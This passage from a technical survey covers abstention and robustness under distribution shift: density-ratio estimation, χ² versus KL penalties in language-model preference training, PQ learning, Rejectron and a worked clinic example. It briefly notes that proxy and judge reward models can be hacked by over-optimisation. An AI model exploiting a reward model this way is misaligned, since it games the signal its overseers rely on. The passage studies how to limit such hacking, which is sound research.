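The guarantee also depends on accurate density ratios. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original code barely trained its discriminator. In the traffic environment, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, the loss of a network that always gives each policy a probability of one half. With more training, the loss fell below 0.2.

Better estimates improved ORPO's worst-case return in all four environments where Liu and colleagues tested them. In the traffic environment, they also halved the time ORPO spent on unvisited pairs. The true reward rose in the pandemic and insulin environments and fell in the other two. The extra training increased the total time for the insulin environment from about 7 hours to 37.

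Liu and colleagues prove that the average error in the estimated ratios shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, apart from a term that depends on the discriminator's design. Halving this part of the error takes 16 times as much data. They assume that every ratio lies between two fixed positive limits, which rules out unvisited pairs, where the worst case is most severe. In the pandemic and insulin environments, the discriminator flagged no unvisited pairs for any policy, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have failed to detect them.

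### χ² penalties for language models

Language models have far more possible responses than anyone can sample, so almost every response is rare under the reference model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, under the usual KL penalty of strength λ, the best possible gain in the optimised reward is λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the reference model and the new model. Developers can estimate this gain from the reference model's responses before training. With a proxy reward, however, the result moves further from the ideal as the proxy's error grows or the penalty weakens.

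Other researchers have changed the penalty itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's preferences between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. It scores each response by log u, where u is the response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model, and trains the model so that the preferred response scores higher. In 2024 Audrey Huang and others proposed χPO, which adds a χ² penalty. *SquareχPO* (2025) explains that this changes the formula only by replacing log u with u + log u.

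That small change greatly reduces how much the model has to change. To give a response a score of 10, DPO has to make it about 22,000 times as likely as before, while χPO has to make it only about 8 times as likely. *SquareχPO* extends the method to training that must protect privacy and withstand corrupted data. *RSPO* (2025) uses a wider range of divergences in self-play, where a model learns by competing against versions of itself.

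The case for χ² is strongest when the proxy's mean squared error under the reference model is limited, as both correlation bounds require. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, χ² scored only slightly higher than KL, 16.94 against 16.81, with another reward model as the judge. They found this judge could also be hacked with enough optimisation, so they did not train a language model on it for comparison.

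## Learning when to abstain from finite data

The clinic's policy depends on the classifier's average cost at the hospital and on how common each kind of scan is in both places. The clinic has to estimate these numbers from samples. The examples below use the second hospital's mix of scans and a fee of 5 unless stated otherwise.

### Estimating the budget

Suppose the hospital checks 10,000 random scans that played no part in training the classifier, and finds no mistakes. The classifier might still make a mistake on about 3 scans in 10,000, because an audit of this size would then have a 5% chance of finding none. The audit therefore limits how often mistakes happen, but not how much they cost. If no mistake can cost more than 1,000, the average cost is at most 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.3, with 95% confidence. Without a cap on the cost of a mistake, the audit can't bound the average cost, because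 it could easily miss a rare and very costly kind of scan.

With ε = 0.3, the clinic keeps the same policy and its guaranteed cost falls from 2.4 to 1.56. If a mistake could cost 100,000, the same perfect audit would give a budget of 30, and the clinic should always ask the radiologist.

The bound of 0.3 is low because the audit found nothing. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible losses, would allow an average cost of about 12. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance, which is zero here, and gives about 0.9.

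### Estimating the density ratios

To estimate density ratios, the clinic needs scans from both places but no diagnoses. With only three kinds of scan, it can count the scans of each kind. Children make up 5% of the hospital's scans, but their share of a random sample of 1,000 would usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. The estimated ratio for children would then be between 4.7 and 8.3, while the true ratio is 6.

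Underestimating a ratio is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the clinic believed that children made up 10% of the hospital's scans and adults without implants 65%, it would calculate a ratio of 3 for children, use the classifier for 40% of them and expect a guaranteed cost of 2.1. The true worst case would be 3.3. If it instead overestimated the ratio for children at 8.3, it would use the classifier for about 14% of them, and the worst case would be 2.48, slightly above the optimum of 2.4.

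Whole images are too varied to count, but the clinic can train a discriminator, as ORPO does. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of scans from both places and gives scan x a probability s of coming from the clinic, the estimated ratio is s/(1 − s). The estimate is very sensitive to s when s is near 1. For example, a change in s from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the ratio from 99 to 999.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this uncertainty on a system that must answer at least a chosen share of the new cases and get at most a chosen share of its answers wrong. If the data can't establish that a policy meets both requirements, the system refuses to certify any. The paper proves that if we know only an upper limit on the density ratios, no procedure can reliably certify a policy for every problem where both requirements can be met with some margin,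 however large the samples. This is because, if cases never repeat exactly, the samples may not show whether the new cases are ones the classifier gets wrong.

They get around this by assuming that the ratio is constant within each of a fixed list of groups, as it is within the clinic's three kinds of scan. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified a policy in 583 when it had the exact ratios, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. Neither version certified a policy that violated the guarantee. A simple plug-in method, which comes without that guarantee, violated it significantly often in 662 settings. On a real task, where a system set up on one collection of reading questions answered questions about news articles, Liu and colleagues' method did not certify any policy.

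Reweighting with exact weights can also leave many requests unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports tests on requests to a virtual assistant, some of which are outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the precision of a policy set for the old mix fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered more requests but with lower precision.

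### Timestamps and the choice of features

As we saw, the policy abstains on everything if the description of a case includes its date. Taylor, who raised this problem, hoped an extra constraint on the classifier might solve it, but did not propose one.

The clinic can leave the date out of its description of a scan. In general, a coarser description never raises the calculated cost, because a test that uses less information about each scan can't be better at telling the clinic's scans from the hospital's. Leaving out the date lowers the guaranteed cost from 5, the cost of always asking, to 2.4. This improvement depends entirely on the assumption that, for a given kind of scan, the date doesn't affect the cost of relying on the classifier.

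The same step can produce a false guarantee when the ignored feature matters. Suppose the clinic ignores implants and distinguishes only adults from children. It would calculate a guaranteed cost of 2.05 and use the classifier for all adults and about 12% of children. But if the mistakes are all on adults with implants, each of whom incurs a cost of 4, the clinic's average cost is 2.52. The guarantee fails because adults with implants are a larger share of adults at the clinic than at the hospital, which raises the average cost over adults.

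Assuming a limit on how quickly costs can change is a compromise between ignoring the date and treating every new case as unknown. Suppose the expected cost of using the classifier on any kind of scan rises by at most 0.1 a month, and the audit is six months old. Each use may cost up to 0.6 more than the audit implies. Adding 0.6 to the cost of every use is equivalent to lowering the fee to 4.4 and adding 0.6 to the total. The clinic's policy stays the same, but its guaranteed cost rises from 2.4 to 2.86. The hospital could look for evidence of such a limit by training a classifier on older scans and auditing it on newer ones.

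Density ratios do not help without a limit on how much the right outcomes can change. *Available Guardrails* also tested shifts in which the mix of requests stayed the same but the right outcomes changed, so the density ratios could not reveal the problem. When the shift reached 5%, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 0.913, but only by roughly halving the share of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered nothing. Monitoring was too slow to protect users. With 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

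### Min-max abstention

A new date should matter only if the right answer might depend on it. Kalai and Kanade make this precise by restricting the adversary to rules that a learner considers possible. They assume that one rule in a known class labels every case correctly, both in training and afterwards. The learner has n labelled training cases, n unlabelled test cases and a classifier h that gets every training label right. The version space is the set of rules in the class that agree with all the training labels, any of which could be the true rule.

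A mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs k. The learner chooses a use probability πᵢ for each test case xᵢ to solve

min over π of max over g of (1/n)·Σ [πᵢ·1{g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)} + (1 − πᵢ)k],

where g ranges over the version space and the indicator equals 1 when g and h disagree. Nothing in this expression is unknown, so the learner can solve it without estimating any density ratio.

Suppose each scan has a single measurement, and the class contains every rule that calls a scan abnormal above some threshold. All the training scans are either below 3 and normal or above 5 and abnormal, and h puts the threshold at 4. A new scan that measures 100 may have a training probability of zero, so Taylor's rule would reject it. But every rule in the version space calls it abnormal, so the min-max learner relies on h. The rules disagree only between 3 and 5. If 10% of the test scans fall there, evenly spread,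 relying on h could cost up to 0.05 per test scan, because the true threshold could be at 3 or at 5. With a fee of 0.2 per scan, asking about all of them costs 0.02 per test scan, so asking is better.

Dates work the same way. If the class contains a rule that agrees with h until the end of the training period and reverses every answer afterwards, the learner has no basis for trusting h on later cases. If no rule in the class uses the date, the date has no effect. The designer must therefore still decide whether the date matters when choosing the class of rules.

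#### The bound

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension v of the class, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Let

εₙ = 2v·log₂(3n)/n.

Kalai and Kanade prove that the learner's expected loss on a new test case is at most

min over d ≥ 1 of k·Σ max(0, p_test(x) − d·p_train(x)) + dεₙ.

The sum is the hockey-stick divergence, also called excess mass. The bound therefore has the same form as Taylor's expression F(d), except that εₙ, a bound on the error from learning, replaces the audited budget ε, and d must be at least 1.

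Suppose v = 10, k = 0.2 and n = 10,000, so εₙ is about 0.03. If the clinic's scans differ from the hospital's only in the shares of the three kinds, the best d is again 1.2. The excess mass is 0.24, all from children. The bound is then 0.2 × 0.24 + 1.2 × 0.03, or about 0.084, compared with a cost of 0.2 for always asking.

The proof uses Taylor's rule. Someone who knew both distributions could follow a clipped policy that abstains on case x with probability max(0, 1 − d·p_train(x)/p_test(x)), which is one minus Taylor's use probability. The learner doesn't know the distributions, but it minimises the worst-case loss over all policies, including this one, so its worst-case loss is no higher. The proof then bounds the clipped policy's loss in two parts. The excess mass comes from the fees for abstaining. The cases on which the policy relies on h are at most d times as common as in training,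 so the worst-case error on them is at most d times the error on fresh training cases.

That last error is small because a bad rule has little chance of staying in the version space. Suppose we draw 2n training cases and split them at random into a labelled half and a fresh half. If two rules disagree on m of these cases, the chance that every disagreement falls in the fresh half is at most 2^(−m). The VC dimension limits how many different rules we have to consider, so with high probability no two rules in the version space disagree on more than a few fresh cases.

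A learner can find the worst rule with ordinary training software. The learner makes many copies of each labelled training case, then adds test cases labelled with the opposite of h's answer, in numbers proportional to their use probabilities. A program that minimises errors on this artificial data will find a rule that fits the training labels and disagrees with h as much as possible. Repeating this search gives nearly optimal use probabilities in a number of steps polynomial in n. But exact error minimisation is NP-hard for many simple classes, and with neural networks the search is not guaranteed to find the worst rule. For linear regression, Kalai and Kanade give an algorithm in which every step is efficient.

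The bound also holds if an adversary who knows h replaces a share γ of otherwise ordinary test cases. The loss is then at most kγ, as if the learner had known which cases to reject, plus a small learning error. This assumes that the adversary can't change the true rule. The classification result also assumes that some rule in the class is always right, so noisy labels are a problem for it.

### Counting rejections on training cases

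Kalai and Kanade built on *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which gave the first guarantees of this kind for every class with a finite VC dimension. Its model, PQ learning, has no fee for abstaining. It limits the sum of the rate at which the system makes unrejected mistakes on test cases and the rate at which it would reject cases from the training distribution. No fixed limit on rejected test cases is possible, because all of them might be unlike anything in training. But the rejection rate on test cases is at most the rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions.

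The Rejectron algorithm starts with a classifier h that fits the training labels. It looks for another classifier that agrees with h on the training cases but disagrees with it on many test cases, and rejects every case on which the two disagree. It repeats this until no such classifier is left.

An attacker who finds a single mistake can submit it thousands of times. A system that judges each case alone can't detect the repetition, but Rejectron can reject the whole cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and added capitals to the test set. A simple version of a related algorithm, which chooses what to reject without labels, was highly accurate on the letters it accepted and rejected mostly capitals.

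The PQ guarantee improves more slowly with data than the guarantee in the model with a fee. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sum of the two PQ rates shrinks like √(v/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general. The learning error in the model with a fee shrinks like v/n. For v = 10 and n = 10,000, these are about 0.03 and 0.001. The difference comes from cases that are common at test time but rare in training. If they make up a share √(v/n) of the training distribution, rejecting them all adds √(v/n) to the training rejection rate, while accepting them may add a similar amount to the error rate. In the other model, the fee applies to rejected test cases, so the learner can reject these cases without a penalty for also rejecting them in training.

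Both papers warn that rejections may affect some groups more than others. The clinic's optimal policy sends 80% of children and no adults to the radiologist, so children might wait longer. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied training data in such situations, even at greater expense.

Later work looks for classes where a PQ learner can be fast without a separate error-minimising program. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives such a learner for halfspaces, which are rules that split the space of cases with a flat boundary, when the training cases follow a Gaussian distribution. For any fixed error, its running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) covers rules that combine several halfspaces.

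#### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert over many steps, such as a self-driving car trained on dry roads that then drives in a blizzard. The learner sees the expert's actions in the training environment, but in the new environment it sees only the states the expert passes through. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one its expected cost before stopping must be close to the expert's.

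The agent follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a few others that also fit them, called validators. It stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. A small set of validators is enough. Suppose an adversary draws a possible expert from some distribution of policies, and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the adversary's policy is strictly the first of the K + 1 to disagree with the agent is at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators, this bound is 1%. The minimax theorem then gives the learner a single way of drawing validators that works against every possible expert.

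The number of demonstrations needed grows like log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε is now the allowed error. It doesn't depend on the number of steps, provided the total cost of a run stays bounded. Treating each step as a separate PQ problem would multiply the number of demonstrations by the square of the number of steps, or 10,000 for a task with 100 steps. If the expert's actions are random, Goel and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations grows at least as fast as 1/ε³.

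### Minimax risk classifiers and double weighting

So far, the learner has trained a classifier and then decided when to use it. A minimax risk classifier accounts for the worst case during training. The learner measures averages of chosen features in the labelled data, such as the average brightness of scans with pneumonia. It uses these averages as moment constraints, which define an ambiguity set of possible distributions, and picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set.

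When the mix of cases changes between training and test, the training averages need adjusting. One approach weights each training case by its density ratio w(x), but if some ratios are very large, a few training cases dominate the averages. Another multiplies the features of each test case by 1/w(x), which can make the classifier overconfident on cases that were much more common in training.

Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use two weights for each case, with a constant C that limits both:

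test weight = min{C·p_train(x)/p_test(x), 1},

training weight = min{p_test(x)/p_train(x), C}.

The test weight is Taylor's use probability with C in place of d. The test distribution times the test weight equals the training distribution times the training weight, so the adjusted averages match. They match even if some cases occur in only one distribution. The weights for the clinic, with C = 1.2, are as follows.

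| Kind of scan | Density ratio | Test weight | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no implant | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Adult, implant | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Child | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A low test weight lowers the classifier's confidence instead of making it abstain. As the weight approaches zero, the classifier gives every label the same probability. In return, the estimates become more reliable. The bound on their sampling error is proportional to the largest training weight divided by √n, so cutting that weight from 6 to 1.2 lowers the bound as much as using 25 times as many training cases.

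Segovia-Martín and colleagues estimated both sets of weights from the samples by making weighted averages of the two match, without first estimating either distribution. They compared the method with five others on 21 small classification problems. The largest gains were on newsgroup messages, where the training and test messages came from different periods. On the five newsgroup problems, the method's error rates were 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.34 to 0.41 for the best rival in each. On the other 16 problems, the best rival's error rate was at most 0.03 higher, and on four it was slightly lower. These tests were modest even in 2023, with 1,000 training messages per newsgroup problem, but they show that old data can still be useful when the test data come from a different period.

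### Abstaining ensembles

A clinic may know the error rates of several classifiers. In 2015 Akshay Balsubramani and Yoav Freund used such error rates to limit an adversary who chooses the true labels of a set of unlabelled cases. The adversary may choose any labels that keep every classifier's error rate within its limit, so each classifier contributes one budget. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (Balsubramani, 2016) added the option of abstaining at a fixed cost.

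The best policy takes a weighted vote, with each classifier voting +1 or −1. It predicts the sign of the total, and does so with probability

min{1, |total vote|}.

Otherwise it abstains. The weights are the multipliers on the error limits, and the learner finds them by minimising a convex function.

Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of at most 10% and disagree on 10% of cases. A mistake costs 1 and asking costs 0.2. Trusting either classifier alone could cost 0.10. The optimal weights are one half each, so the clinic relies on the classifiers where they agree and asks where they disagree. Exactly one classifier is wrong in each disagreement, which uses up 10 of the 20 percentage points of error they are allowed between them. The remaining 10 points allow both to be wrong on at most 5% of cases, so the guaranteed cost is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07.

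Balsubramani also solves the problem for a decision-maker who has a limited number of abstentions instead of a fee. Such a limit arises, for example, when a radiologist has time for only 50 scans a day. The best policies are the same as for a fixed fee, with the fee acting as the Lagrange multiplier on the limit.

In tests on three data sets, the method did roughly as well as standard classifiers that abstain when a case is near their decision boundary. On census data with a fee of 0.4, for example, its best version had a loss of 0.12, against 0.15 for the standard methods. With a fee of 0.2, a standard method did slightly better, with a loss of 0.09 against 0.10.

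The labelled and unlabelled cases in this work come from the same distribution. Before using the hospital's error rates, the clinic would have to correct them for its own mix of patients. Two classifiers that agree on nearly every child's scan might have learned the same wrong rule from the hospital's adult patients.

### Ratios to an ideal distribution

*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) also uses density ratios to decide when to abstain, but compares the data with a different distribution, an ideal one on which a given classifier would do well. This ideal distribution minimises the classifier's expected loss plus λ times a divergence from the actual data. The system rejects cases that are much rarer in the ideal distribution than in the data. With the KL divergence, the ratio of ideal to actual probability is proportional to exp(−L(x)/λ), where L(x)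 is the expected loss on case x.

This ratio is low exactly where the expected loss is high. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the method therefore recovers Chow's rule, under which a system abstains whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Reversing the sign of the loss in the same calculation gives the worst-case distribution in a KL ball around the data.

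*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) lets the ideal distribution change the labels as well as the mix of cases. The ratio then averages exp(−loss/λ) over the possible labels, instead of exponentiating the average loss. This gives more weight to possible low losses, so the system rejects fewer cases at a matching threshold.

In tests on gas-sensor readings, human movements and handwritten digits, Soen and colleagues found that their method matched or outperformed four alternatives when the underlying classifier was well calibrated. None of these tests changed the mix of cases. The method must estimate L(x), and in practice it uses the classifier's own probabilities. Taylor includes an adversary because those probabilities may be wrong on unfamiliar cases.

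*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested how well classifiers choose when to abstain under such changes, including on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers fell further below the accuracy they could have had by abstaining on the right cases. Temperature scaling, which Soen and colleagues used to calibrate their classifiers, made the probabilities more accurate on average but did not close this gap.

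*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found a similar weakness when evidence was missing. Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos, and its confidence changed only modestly when the researchers removed two thirds of the frames.
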